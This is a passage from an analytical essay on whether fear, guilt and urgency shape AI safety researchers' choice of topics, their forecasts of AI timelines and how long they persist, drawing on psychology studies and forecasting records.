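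The *Genealogy of AI Safety* comes nearest to a count of what researchers work on. It reports a large shift from philosophy and strategy to technical work, but this isn't narrowing, because the biggest category took up about two-thirds of activity at the start and takes up slightly less now. The categories are also too broad to be much help, since "technical work" includes studying the insides of models, testing them for dangerous abilities, and trying to build safeguards around them. Finding out whether the field has narrowed would require sorting papers into much smaller topics, year by year, as Azoulay and colleagues did with keywords.

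If the field has narrowed, several things other than fear or guilt could explain it. Hendrycks blames the views of Anthropic's leaders and of associated grantmakers. If a few funders like a topic, researchers will work on it whatever they feel about extinction.

Mentors may influence what researchers explore as much as pressure does. Applications to MATS rose roughly twentyfold in three years, and a newcomer who gets in will usually work on something her mentor understands. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, wrote with Sarah Wiegreffe in 2024 that the demand for supervision had also pushed some established language researchers towards mechanistic interpretability. They joked that the attractions included funding and free pizza.

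Researchers at AI companies have another reason to avoid certain subjects. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. Researchers may not want to spend months on a result that the company won't let them publish. Some researchers outside the companies avoid other subjects because they think their work will seem less relevant without access to the newest models.

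People also choose problems they can make progress on, and copy people who have made progress. Both habits can be sensible. But if a hundred students each copy a famous paper because it looks promising, its popularity soon stops being evidence that it is.

Urgency seems to affect how safety researchers share their work. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years might think, "We can't be standing around writing." Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Researchers who skip journals and conferences lose contact with people outside their own circle. Academics who study language models complain that newcomers to interpretability don't engage with their conferences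 and so keep reinventing existing methods.

This looks like the first part of threat rigidity, in which people take in information from fewer sources. But David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has heard safety researchers outside universities give three reasons for not publishing in the usual places: they already work with everyone they want to talk to, they don't know how to write machine learning papers, and they are too busy and nobody wants to do it. Only the third reason has much to do with time, and busy people in every field give it.

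Some of the most alarmed people have also changed direction, contrary to what the theory predicts. MIRI changed its main strategy in 2017 and again in 2023, both times partly because its leaders thought time was running out. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up its most ambitious goal partly because it wanted results in case AGI came soon, which moved it away from a crowded topic. Urgency can make people abandon a method that isn't working, when curious and comfortable researchers might have stuck with it, and so leave the field more varied.

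### What would settle it

No study has measured AI safety researchers' motives and compared them with their choice of topics. So the claim that fear or guilt has narrowed the field rests on experiments with volunteers, research in other sciences, and the impressions of people who work in AI safety.

The rival explanations do make different predictions:

| Cause of concentration | What we would expect to see |
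|---|---|
| Funding | Researchers change topics when a large funder changes its priorities |
| Mentors | Fellows work on their mentor's topic, and many stay with it afterwards |
| Ease of progress | A topic grows after someone releases a tool or model that makes it easier |
| Imitation | A topic grows after a famous result, including among people who can't say why it matters |
| Pressure | Of two researchers with the same funder, mentor and timelines, the more frightened or guilty one chooses the more familiar method |

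A training programme could test the last of these. It could ask applicants about their motives and timelines, and later have judges who haven't seen the answers rate how far each fellow's project departs from that person's earlier work. The fairest comparison would be between fellows who share a mentor.

If pressure narrows researchers' choices by 0.20 standard deviations, the average effect of stress in Huang and Yu's analysis, the study would need about 780 people, 390 in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is most of the 1,100 people who were working in the field in 2025. If the effect were 0.45, the study would need only about 160 people in total. More than 2,000 fellowship places are expected in 2026, so the larger study is just about possible if several programmes work together.

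## Does urgency bias judgements about timelines and priorities?

A researcher who thinks powerful AI is two years away will choose different work from one who expects it in 2045, so a mistaken date can waste more effort than a narrow choice of methods. Valentine, Taylor, Salamon and Schmied all gave reasons to expect mistaken beliefs, but they based their arguments mostly on people they knew. Psychologists have studied two of the mechanisms in experiments, and the two have opposite effects. People tend to doubt conclusions they don't want, which should make a frightening idea harder to believe, but fear also makes dangers seem more likely.

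### Wanting a conclusion

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) describes an experiment in which volunteers read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine, and so had something to lose if the article was right, found it less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, and women showed it only when the article called the danger serious.

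Kunda argues that people who want a conclusion search their memories for facts and rules that support it. They don't realize that they would have remembered different ones if they had wanted a different conclusion. But they can't believe whatever they like, because they need a justification that would persuade a neutral observer. In another caffeine experiment, readers with a reason to reject a study listed fewer strengths in its methods and rated them as weaker, but they could still tell the study's better parts from its worse ones.

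Someone in AI safety may have conflicting wishes about whether the arguments for doom are right. She would rather not die, which should make her doubt them, as the heavy caffeine users doubted the article. But she may also have given up another career, frightened her parents, and made most of her friends through the field, and she would look foolish if AI turned out to be harmless. Both wishes can affect which evidence she notices. These experiments don't show which is stronger, so a critic who accuses her of motivated reasoning still needs evidence of which way it biases her.

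People may also reject unwelcome evidence because it conflicts with what they already believe, rather than because they wish it were false. Smokers found the US Surgeon General's report on smoking less persuasive than non-smokers did, but they may already have thought smoking was safer. The men in the first caffeine experiment are a useful comparison because they presumably shared the women's beliefs about caffeine but not their stake in the answer. Without a comparison like that, we can't tell whether an alarmed researcher who dismisses a reassuring paper is protecting her beliefs or reasoning from other things she has read.

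Wanting to get the answer right can also improve people's judgement. Some experimenters gave volunteers more reason to avoid mistakes without making either answer more attractive, for example by telling them they would have to justify their judgements. The volunteers then relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes, and were less prone to *anchoring*, staying too close to the first number one sees. In one study they also predicted other people's answers to a personality test more accurately and were less overconfident. Telling people they would have to justify their judgements helped only if they were told before they saw the evidence. Time pressure made the same kinds of bias worse.

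Believing that little time is left is different from feeling rushed. A researcher who thinks AI matters enormously, and would accept whatever date the evidence supports, has good reason to examine that evidence carefully. But if she feels too rushed to do so, she will probably rely on whatever she read first. Hurry alone doesn't favour early dates, since a newcomer who starts with AI 2027 may keep their estimate too close to 2027, and one who starts with a sceptical article predicting 2060 may keep theirs too close to 2060.

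Urgency may, however, lead people to settle for less evidence. In an experiment by Sanitioso and Kunda, volunteers had to decide how many athletic competitions they would want to watch before predicting the season's rankings. Those who expected watching to be hard work were more likely to believe that a few competitions would make the results much more predictable, so they could conclude that a small sample was enough. Kunda points out that they may just have thought harder about the question. But a tired researcher deciding whether to rerun a test twice or ten times has the same reason to believe that two reruns are enough.

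### Fear and estimates of danger

Lerner and Keltner (2001) report the best-known experiments on fear and risk in *Fear, anger, and risk*. In the largest, 601 people estimated their chances of various life events, such as having a heart attack or marrying someone wealthy. Fearful people were more pessimistic than others, and angry people were more optimistic. Since anger is also unpleasant, a bad mood doesn't explain the result. Lerner and Keltner found the same pattern when they induced fear or anger in volunteers.

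In *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025) repeated three of the four experiments with 780 Americans online. People rated their chances of 23 events against those of others of the same age and gender, on a scale from −4 to 4. More fearful people were again more pessimistic, with a correlation of −0.39. About 63% of the time, the more fearful person in a randomly chosen pair would also be the more pessimistic.

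Some of that link may come from general unhappiness, because fearful people were also much less happy. The link was about half as strong once Lu and colleagues took happiness and anger into account. Their replication also left out the experiment that had made people afraid, so it doesn't show that fear causes pessimism.

*Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* gives better evidence of cause. It studied a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88 after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Making people more afraid led them to estimate higher risks and plan more precautions, and making them angry had the opposite effect. Terrorism is a closer comparison to AI than heart attacks are, because it was a public danger that nobody knew how to estimate. The study also suggests that people who are furious with AI companies may judge the risks differently from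 people who are afraid of what the companies build.

Pessimistic estimates can still be accurate. When Lu and colleagues asked people to compare their chances of bad events, such as having a car stolen, with those of similar people, the average answer was 1.28 points on the optimistic side. Accurate answers should average near zero, though for rare events most people can have a below-average risk. Based on the published figures, someone two standard deviations more fearful than average would be expected to score about 0.4, which is still slightly optimistic, so fear may have cancelled part of an existing error. For good events, the average person was already too pessimistic, and fearful people were more pessimistic still.

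To find out whether alarmed people are wrong about AI, we need predictions that have come due.

### How forecasts of AI progress turned out

Since early 2025, nearly everyone has predicted too little AI progress. If fear distorts forecasts in the way the experiments suggest, we would expect alarmed people to have predicted too much, because each new AI ability is bad news to someone who expects doom.

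In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours and had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he is not a detached observer. The superforecasters in his comparison are people with excellent records of predicting geopolitical events. FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are sets of hard problems in mathematics and programming.

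| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
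| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (AI 2027) | About $65 billion |
| When AI would solve a mathematics problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers) | Apparently September 2026, though full validation of the result could take years |

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Todd predicted more progress than most on the two sets of problems in the table, but still far too little.

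Company leaders were the main group to expect too much, and their error was small. Things they predicted within six months tended to take six to eighteen. A reader of Todd's *The case for AGI by 2030* had objected to his quoting them, because chief executives are under pressure to please investors and nobody asks tobacco companies whether tobacco is safe. Executives do have that incentive, which is much the one Taylor described, but superforecasters, who had nothing to sell, were further off.

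The Forecasting Research Institute has compared more and less worried groups. In its 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. The institute later scored some of their short-term forecasts, including whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, and it happened in July 2025. The experts were less wrong, but they also knew more about AI, which is a simpler explanation than worry.

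According to The Cognitive Revolution, Ajeya Cotra, who defends working out of guilt, came third among more than 400 people in an AI Digest survey that asked for forecasts of AI progress in 2025. The show's host, Nathan Labenz, who signed a petition for a ban on superintelligence that October, came 23rd. Their results are evidence against the view that guilt and alarm ruin a person's judgement about timelines, but weak evidence, because they cover only two people and those who forecast badly have less reason to mention their rank.

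The typical entrant did fairly well too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath, against a result of 40.7%. The median was somewhat low for simple computer tasks (60% against 72.6%) and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills. So the forecasters who followed AI closely enough to enter showed no sign of overestimating its progress.

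Cotra's next forecasts were too cautious. In January 2026, her median forecast was that by the end of the year, AI would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. She gave only a 20% chance that the figure would exceed about 40 hours. Within weeks, a new model had reached roughly 12 hours, although the uncertainty ranged from 5 to 66 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours.

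In January she had also given a 10% chance that AI would be doing all AI research, with no humans needed, by the end of 2026. Several other forecasters, including some who generally expected AI sooner than she did, told her this seemed a bit high. People in the field evidently can tell each other when they seem to be expecting AI progress too soon.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

AI 2027 offers the best support for an alarm bias, because it predicted AI somewhat too soon. Todd reports that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, something the scenario placed at the end of 2027, about 32 months after publication, would happen between spring 2028 and early 2029. That error, between a few months and just over a year, makes AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts Todd looked at. Its revenue forecast was too low, as most people's were.

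Daniel Kokotajlo has also changed his estimates in response to evidence. He had already lengthened his timelines by mid-2025, and in November 2025 he said that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario and that he was now telling people "around 2030". If the pace that Todd reports continues, the later date may turn out to be too cautious.

### What the forecasting record can't show

Together, these results are strong evidence against the idea that alarmed people expect AI much too early. Superforecasters, AI researchers and the public all predicted slower progress than alarmed people did, and these calmer forecasts were the least accurate. If alarmed people had a large bias towards early dates, it should have shown up in that comparison.

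A smaller bias could still exist without showing in the record. Suppose a milestone is really 20 months away, ordinary caution leads everyone to add 50% to the wait, and fear then takes 20% off. A calm forecaster would predict 30 months and a frightened one 24. The frightened forecaster would be closer, but only because her two errors partly cancel. Without the ordinary caution, she would predict 16 months, which is too early.

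Todd attributes his forecasting errors to causes that have little to do with emotion. AI progress sped up after 2024, and in early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly benchmark scores climb once they start rising. On the curve that benchmarks tend to follow, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like going from 10% to 12%. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved.

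The table also provides less evidence than six independent results would, since mathematics scores, programming scores and revenue all rose partly because the same models got better. If progress had returned to its older, slower trend, the same worried forecasters might have been too early on several questions at once, and critics would have called that proof of hysteria. A slow period would better distinguish people who reasoned well from people who always expect AI soon, because both can look right when progress is fast.

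Public forecasting contests may also show people's judgement at its best, because entrants know in advance that someone will score their answers. That knowledge is much like the warning that reduced bias in the experiments. A person can give AI Digest a sensible median and still lie awake convinced that she has a year left, and that conviction may be what she acts on when she decides whether to have a child or work through the weekend.

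People have also predicted AI's capabilities more accurately than its effects on the world. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that within about five years radiologists would no longer be needed to read scans. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) reports that he now attributes the mistake to hospitals doing more scans once reading them became cheaper, and to having based his picture of the job on a former student who disliked people and did nothing but interpret scans. Hinton wasn't yet known for warning about AI, so fear probably didn't cause the mistake.

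Hanania makes a similar distinction in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*. He thinks the people who predicted rapid improvement were clearly right, but asks where the economic growth and job losses are. Todd had said that most of the economy would carry on as normal for a while, and it has.

An AI catastrophe would be an effect on the world, so a good record on benchmarks says little about its probability. Consider a sceptic who gives a 60% chance that superhuman AI arrives this century and a 0.5% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe. Her overall estimate is 0.3%. If the past two years persuade her that such AI is certain to arrive, the estimate rises only to 0.5%. Someone who starts from the same 60% but thinks catastrophe would be 40% likely goes from 24% to 40%. They can agree completely about dates and still disagree by a factor of 80. (The sceptic might also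 decide that a faster arrival is more dangerous, but that takes a further argument.)

Discussion doesn't seem to close this gap easily. In a Forecasting Research Institute project published in 2024, eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics spent weeks examining each other's reasons. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from about 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' stayed near 0.1%. At least one group must be badly wrong, but forecasting scores from 2025 or 2026 can't show which.

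### Betting everything on short timelines

Even an accurate forecast can lead to bad priorities. People often reason that if AI might arrive by 2027, they should work as though it will, because little else would matter in that case. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) examines this inference by comparing scenarios in which AI takes over all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It uses *leverage* to mean how much good an effort would do if a given timeline turned out to be right.

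There are good reasons to think people have more leverage if powerful AI arrives early. Few others would have started working on the danger, and the risk of AI taking over would be higher, leaving more to remove. But later arrival gives the field time to grow and understand the problem. The effective altruism movement has historically grown by 10–25% a year, and eight years at those rates would make it about two to six times as large.

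Forethought also considers how good the future would be if humanity avoided an AI takeover, which people usually leave out. Preventing a takeover achieves less if a handful of people then seize control of the world, or if a war or an engineered pandemic follows. Two authors estimated the chances of avoiding these and other failures, and multiplied the estimates together. On their scale, 1 is roughly the best future people could hope for.

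| AI does all AI research by the end of | One author's value for the future without a takeover | The other author's value |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

The 2027 scenario does worse than the 2035 one mainly because a sudden takeoff makes it easier for a few people to take power. The 2045 scenario does worse because both authors expect China to have more influence by then. Multiplying the first author's separate estimates for 2045 gives nearly 0.16, but this doesn't change the order of the scenarios.

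Preventing a takeover is worth 29% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one on the first author's figures, and 54% more on the second's. So a researcher who could lower the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would need to lower it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good.

Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start at once would pass that test. It therefore thinks they probably have the most leverage if AI arrives towards the short end of a two-to-ten-year range. Donors have more leverage towards the long end, because nobody can spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year. Work on making the future better, rather than preventing a takeover, probably matters most if AI is more than ten years away.

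The estimates are shaky. The two authors put the chance that people with good enough values end up in power in the 2027 scenario at 57% and 16%, and they call many of their numbers guesses. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could rank the short scenario first. Still, the estimates are enough to show that short timelines don't automatically deserve priority, and anyone who assumes they do would need to make the comparison for their own work.

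Researchers also have to multiply leverage by the probability of each scenario. A researcher might be able to remove three units of risk if AI arrived in 2027 and 1.5 units if it arrived in 2035, when each unit is worth 1.4 times as much. Her leverage is then 3 in the early scenario and 2.1 in the later one. If she thinks the early scenario has a 15% chance and the later one 50%, the early one contributes 0.45 to the expected good and the later one 1.05. If each of her possible plans suits only one scenario, she should usually choose the plan for the later one.

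Some choices don't require a bet on how long timelines will be. Forethought notes that a team built for short timelines can move to other problems if timelines turn out to be long. But supporting a promising local politician, or helping to build an AI safety community in China, takes years to produce results. People who put off such work until they are sure there is time may find that they should have started in 2026.

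Experiments give little support for the idea that fear makes people choose the most dramatic scenario without multiplying its probability by its stakes. Lerner and Keltner gave volunteers a problem about a disease, in which they chose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble. Fearful people preferred the safer option, which would if anything make them less inclined to bet everything on one outcome. When Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment, fear had almost no association with people's choices (a correlation of −0.03). Fear may change how likely a danger seems to people without changing their willingness to gamble.

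### Reasons to believe that things are fine

The people in the caffeine experiments doubted a danger because they had something to lose by believing in it, whereas critics of doom tend to look for bias among the frightened. An engineer at an AI company has a comparable stake. If she accepts that her work may help to kill everyone, she may lose sleep and have to give up her salary and colleagues. Dismissing the argument brings immediate relief. The women in the first experiment were most doubtful when the danger was serious, and extinction is among the most serious dangers.

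Loyalty can affect reasoning even when it is pretended. In one experiment, volunteers estimated the probability that a certain car was green. People usually ignore how common green cars are in this kind of question, but volunteers who answered as though they were the green car company's lawyer used that information and gave much lower estimates when green cars were rare. Kunda cautions that they may have searched harder for relevant information rather than more selectively, because the experiment didn't show whether they would also have used the statistic when it hurt their client.

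So a defensive employee at an AI company may make a good argument. Someone who works on a model's release might be the first to notice that an alarming test used an unrealistic prompt, but she may look much less carefully for flaws in a reassuring test. Outsiders can check her argument about the prompt, but they can't easily see which flaws she didn't look for.

Researchers who worry about AI also have a motive to reach comforting conclusions, because they want their projects to help. In another experiment, volunteers received good or bad results on a test of social sensitivity and then read two studies, one finding that such tests were valid and one finding that they weren't. Those with good results thought the favourable study was better conducted. A researcher who has spent three years on a method for detecting deception in AI may read two evaluations of it in the same way. She can be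 too pessimistic about AI and too optimistic about her own method, as we would roughly expect from Schmied's argument.

These comforting biases have limits. In studies of persuasion, students read arguments for unwelcome policies, such as higher tuition fees. Those who expected the policy to affect them paid closer attention and were more persuaded by strong arguments than students with nothing at stake were. So people can accept bad news when the case for it is good. Whether an engineer accepts or rejects the case for AI risk, the reason may be something other than denial or an attraction to dread.

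People who work in AI safety are also self-selected. Anyone who found an easy way to dismiss the danger probably went to do something else. We should therefore expect less denial among them than among AI researchers in general, and perhaps more of whatever bias makes the danger seem likely. The same selection makes them poor judges of how convincing their arguments are, since most of the people who weren't convinced aren't in the field.

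### Comparing forecasters by motive

Nobody seems to have compared the forecasting accuracy of AI safety researchers with different motives. Forecasting contests rank entrants, and surveys cover guilt and burnout, but a useful study would measure both accuracy and motives in the same people. It would also need to record whether each forecast was too early or too late, because an accuracy score alone doesn't show the direction of the error.

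Fear and excitement can both make advanced AI seem close, so questions about AI's abilities alone wouldn't be enough to separate their effects. Forecasters would also need to be asked whether safety methods will work, because fear and excitement should affect those answers differently.

| Possible bias | Forecasts of AI's abilities | Forecasts of safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | Too early | Too pessimistic |
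| Excitement about AI | Too early | Too optimistic |
| Denial | Too late | Too optimistic about how safe models are |
| Attachment to one's own project | No particular error | Too optimistic about that project |

Researchers could ask people to forecast whether a particular monitoring method will still catch a dishonest model in a year, or whether a certain safety law will pass. No one can usefully score a forecast of extinction, but the outcomes of these nearer events would show whether pessimistic people are right about the steps that lead to it. The study should compare people with similar jobs and knowledge, so that researchers don't credit calm for accuracy that comes from expertise.

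The study wouldn't have to be large. If fear were linked to forecasts about AI as strongly as it was to people's estimates of their own risks, about 50 forecasters would give an 80% chance of detecting the link. If the link were about half as strong, roughly 195 would be needed. AI Digest's survey for 2025 had more than 400 entrants, so adding a page of questions about fear, guilt and curiosity would probably have been enough.

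Even then, a link between fear and early dates could arise because people who expect AI soon have more to be afraid of. To test whether fear itself leads to earlier forecasts, the organisers could ask a random half of the entrants to write about what frightens them most about AI before they give their forecasts, and the other half to write about something dull. A ten-minute exercise might have little effect, though, on people who have already been frightened for years.

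## Which motives sustain effort for years?

The field loses a researcher who quits after two years, even if her timelines were accurate and her ideas original. Greenberg warned Rodriguez against a boom-and-bust cycle in which frightened people work very hard, burn out and have to rest.

Psychologists have compared the motives of tens of thousands of people, mostly in ordinary jobs. Because few of the studies followed anyone for more than two years, much of the evidence below describes how people with different motives were doing when they were studied, not how long they sustained their effort.

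### Guilt, care and interest in ordinary jobs

*Beyond Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (Van den Broeck, Howard and colleagues, 2021) combined 124 samples of employees who answered questionnaires about why they put effort into their jobs. Ryan and Deci call motivation introjected when people work to avoid guilt, identified when they work out of care they endorse, and intrinsic when they work out of interest. The table gives the correlation of each with four outcomes.

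| Motive | Performance | Burnout | Engagement with the work | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External (rewards and punishments) | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.01 | −0.08 |
| Introjected | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.18 | −0.10 |
| Identified | 0.43 | −0.25 | 0.57 | −0.29 |
| Intrinsic | 0.36 | −0.40 | 0.67 | −0.32 |

Of two employees chosen at random, the one with more identified motivation would also be the better performer about 64% of the time. For introjected motivation, the figure is 59%. (Van den Broeck and colleagues corrected for unreliable questionnaires, and the uncorrected correlations with performance are about a fifth smaller.)

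Introjected motivation therefore goes with somewhat better work, which counts against the view that guilt only hinders it. But people who put pressure on themselves also tend to believe in what they are doing (the two motives correlate at 0.54), and that belief may explain the better work. A rough calculation from the published correlations suggests that, among people who believe in their work equally, one standard deviation more introjected motivation goes with only 0.07 standard deviations more performance, but 0.30 standard deviations more burnout.

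Van den Broeck and colleagues warn that regressions on all the motives at once are unreliable because the motives overlap so much. Their own method, which divides the shared credit among the motives, attributes 35% of the explained variation in performance to identified motivation, 24% to interest and 17% to introjected motivation. This gives guilt more credit than the rough calculation does.

Introjected motivation also covers more than guilt. Some questionnaires ask only whether people work because they would feel guilty or bad if they didn't, while others also ask whether the work makes them proud. Introjected motivation correlated with burnout at 0.37 in six samples that were given a guilt-only questionnaire, but at only 0.06 in 40 samples that were asked about both guilt and pride. This is the most worrying result for anyone who relies on guilt. However, researchers designed the guilt-only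 questionnaire for teachers, so something about teaching may explain part of the difference. In two other samples, where the questions were mainly about avoiding shame and disappointment, there was almost no correlation with burnout (0.01).

Among white-collar workers, the group most similar to AI safety researchers, introjected motivation (working out of guilt or to protect self-worth) had a weaker link with performance (0.17) than identified motivation (working because the goal matters to you, 0.30) or interest (0.24). Introjected motivation had no link with wanting to quit (0.00), while workers with more identified motivation or interest were less likely to want to quit (−0.15 and −0.13).

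All of these are correlations, and most come from surveys that asked about motives and outcomes at the same time. Someone who burns out may lose interest in her job as a result, and someone who does well may come to enjoy it.

*Associations Among Perceived Autonomy Support, Forms of Self-Regulation, and Persistence* (Pelletier, Fortier and colleagues, 2001) gives better evidence about persistence. The researchers measured the motives of 369 competitive swimmers, then checked who was still swimming 10 and 22 months later. Identified and intrinsic motivation predicted staying at both points. Introjected motivation predicted staying at 10 months but not at 22. Pressure from other people made no clear difference at 10 months but was associated with dropping out at 22.

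This is roughly what we would expect if guilt motivates people for a while and then wears off. The swimmers were young, though, and it is easier to give up a sport than a career. The study also observed motives without trying to change them, so swimmers who felt guilty may have differed from the others in ways nobody measured.

### Better work or more of it

Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance*, found that interest in a task correlated more strongly with how well people did it than with how much of it they did. Across 183 samples from schools, workplaces and sport, the correlation was 0.35 with quality, 0.26 with quantity and 0.26 with performance overall. One study of school pupils supplied more than half of the 212,468 people, but the correlation with performance was 0.34 in the workplace samples.

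They then combined these results with an older meta-analysis of financial incentives to estimate what each contributes when the other stays the same. The figures show how many standard deviations of performance go with one standard deviation more of each:

| | Interest | Financial incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of work | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Quantity of work | 0.24 | 0.33 |

The incentive figures may be too high. A later meta-analysis of economics experiments, by a team that included Irsova, corrected for journals' preference for positive results and found that incentives had only a weak effect on performance, even in the laboratory. The figures for interest are mostly correlations. Only five of the studies that Cerasoli and colleagues found had tried to change people's interest, too few to analyse separately.

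None of this tests guilt, because a bonus comes from somebody else. But if guilt works like a bonus, a guilty researcher might run more experiments without running better ones. That would be worthwhile for someone labelling 5,000 examples of model behaviour, but not for someone choosing which behaviour to study.

The link between interest and performance was weaker when rewards depended directly on the task (0.30) than when they depended on it loosely (0.45), though the 0.45 figure is based on only eight samples. A fellow who needs a result this month to win her next position has a reward that depends directly on the task. Curiosity may therefore seem to matter less in AI safety than it would if people had longer contracts.

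### Duty and curiosity together

Researchers can both want to help and enjoy the work, though people who argue about guilt often present these motives as alternatives. In *Does Intrinsic Motivation Fuel the Prosocial Fire?*, Adam Grant (2008) measured both motives in 58 firefighters, then looked at how much overtime they worked. A stronger wish to help was associated with more overtime when the firefighters also enjoyed the job.

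Grant found the same pattern among 140 telephone fundraisers. Those who both wanted to help and enjoyed the work raised the most money a month later, largely because they made more calls. Interest alone had little effect; Cerasoli and colleagues list correlations of only 0.19 and 0.10 between the callers' interest and their results.

If the same is true of AI safety, a researcher who drops a fascinating problem to do something more dutiful may work less, even though she cares as much as before. The newcomer in Benson-Tilsen's dialogue, who gave up animal behaviour for machine learning, would be better off finding a part of machine learning that is as interesting as animal behaviour. However, Grant measured a wish to help rather than guilt, so his results don't show whether guilt combines with curiosity in the same way. They are also correlations, since he didn't change how much anyone cared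 or enjoyed the work.

Grant later helped to find an exception. In *When Job Performance is All Relative*, Menges, Tussing and colleagues used surveys, diaries and daily output records to study people doing monotonous work in a Mexican factory. Among workers who found the job uninteresting, those with a stronger desire to support their families performed better. This desire seemed to help partly by giving them energy, but not by reducing their stress.

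So caring about other people can sometimes make up for boredom. The difference may arise because firefighters can usually refuse overtime, while a factory worker with children has to go to work anyway. It may also be that families are unusually good at motivating people. Menges and colleagues point out that workers love their families, see them constantly, can watch their wages make a difference, and often feel that nobody else will provide for them. Workers also have only a few family members to think about.

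A researcher who wants to protect eight billion strangers has few of these advantages. She will never meet most of them, and she may never find out whether her work made them safer. Rob Bensinger argues that people should work on AI risk for themselves and those they love. With that motive, she would know the people she was trying to protect, but the results would be no easier to see.

### Callings and passions

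Many zookeepers, like many people in AI safety, feel that they were meant to do their work. Bunderson and Thompson (2009) interviewed American zookeepers for *The Call of the Wild* and then surveyed 982 of them. Those with a strong sense of calling found their work more meaningful and important. They were also more likely to see it as a moral duty and to give up pay, free time and comfort for it.

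Bunderson and Thompson describe a calling as a double-edged sword, because an employer can take advantage of people who won't leave. A zoo can pay a devoted keeper badly and still expect her to sit up all night with a sick animal. Salamon described a similar problem in AI safety, where she had heard people use the emergency to excuse poor working conditions. Bunderson and Thompson's survey recorded what keepers were willing to sacrifice at one point in time, so it doesn't show whether those with a calling stayed longer or burned out more.

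Loving the work isn't always safe either. The psychologist Robert Vallerand distinguishes two kinds of passion. People with *harmonious passion* choose to do something they love and can stop when they need to. People with *obsessive passion* also love what they do but feel compelled to keep going, often because their self-esteem depends on it. A researcher who solves puzzles about neural networks until three in the morning may be motivated entirely by curiosity and still be unable to stop.

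Vallerand, Paquet and colleagues (2010) compared the two kinds of passion among nurses in *On the Role of Passion for Work in Burnout*. Nurses with more harmonious passion tended to be more satisfied at work and, through that, less burned out. Those with more obsessive passion tended to have more conflict between work and the rest of life, which was associated with more burnout. The researchers found the same pattern when they followed 258 nurses for six months, which makes it less likely that burnout was simply causing the conflict.

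But obsessive passion can keep people going. In an earlier study of cyclists in Montreal, Vallerand and his colleagues found that those who kept riding through the winter had scored higher on obsessive passion than those who stopped. Riding on icy roads shows persistence, but it also risks injury. Someone who works for years out of compulsion may also find it hard to stop when a project has failed, so years in the field are a poor measure of success.

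### Activists and climate scientists

Activists work on large problems that they may never solve, and many feel personally responsible for them. *Burnout in Social Justice and Human Rights Activists* (Chen and Gorski, 2015) draws on interviews with 22 American activists who had burned out. They described a culture of selflessness, in which people who looked after themselves felt guilty or seemed less committed. That is close to what Greenberg's respondents wrote about AI safety and similar causes. However, because everyone in the study had burned out, it can't show whether activists who lasted felt less guilty.

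In 1964, during the American civil rights movement, hundreds of students applied to spend the summer in Mississippi helping Black residents register to vote, which was dangerous work. About a quarter of those accepted withdrew. *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (McAdam, 1986) used the application forms to compare them with the students who went. Both groups had expressed strong support for the cause, but those who went belonged to more political organisations, had more experience of activism, and had closer ties to other volunteers.

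Turning up for one summer isn't the same as persisting for years, but if friends and experience matter this much, persistence may depend on more than a person's motives. Someone like Ivanov's "Chang", who lives far from anyone else in the field, might gain more from three colleagues nearby than from replacing her guilt with care.

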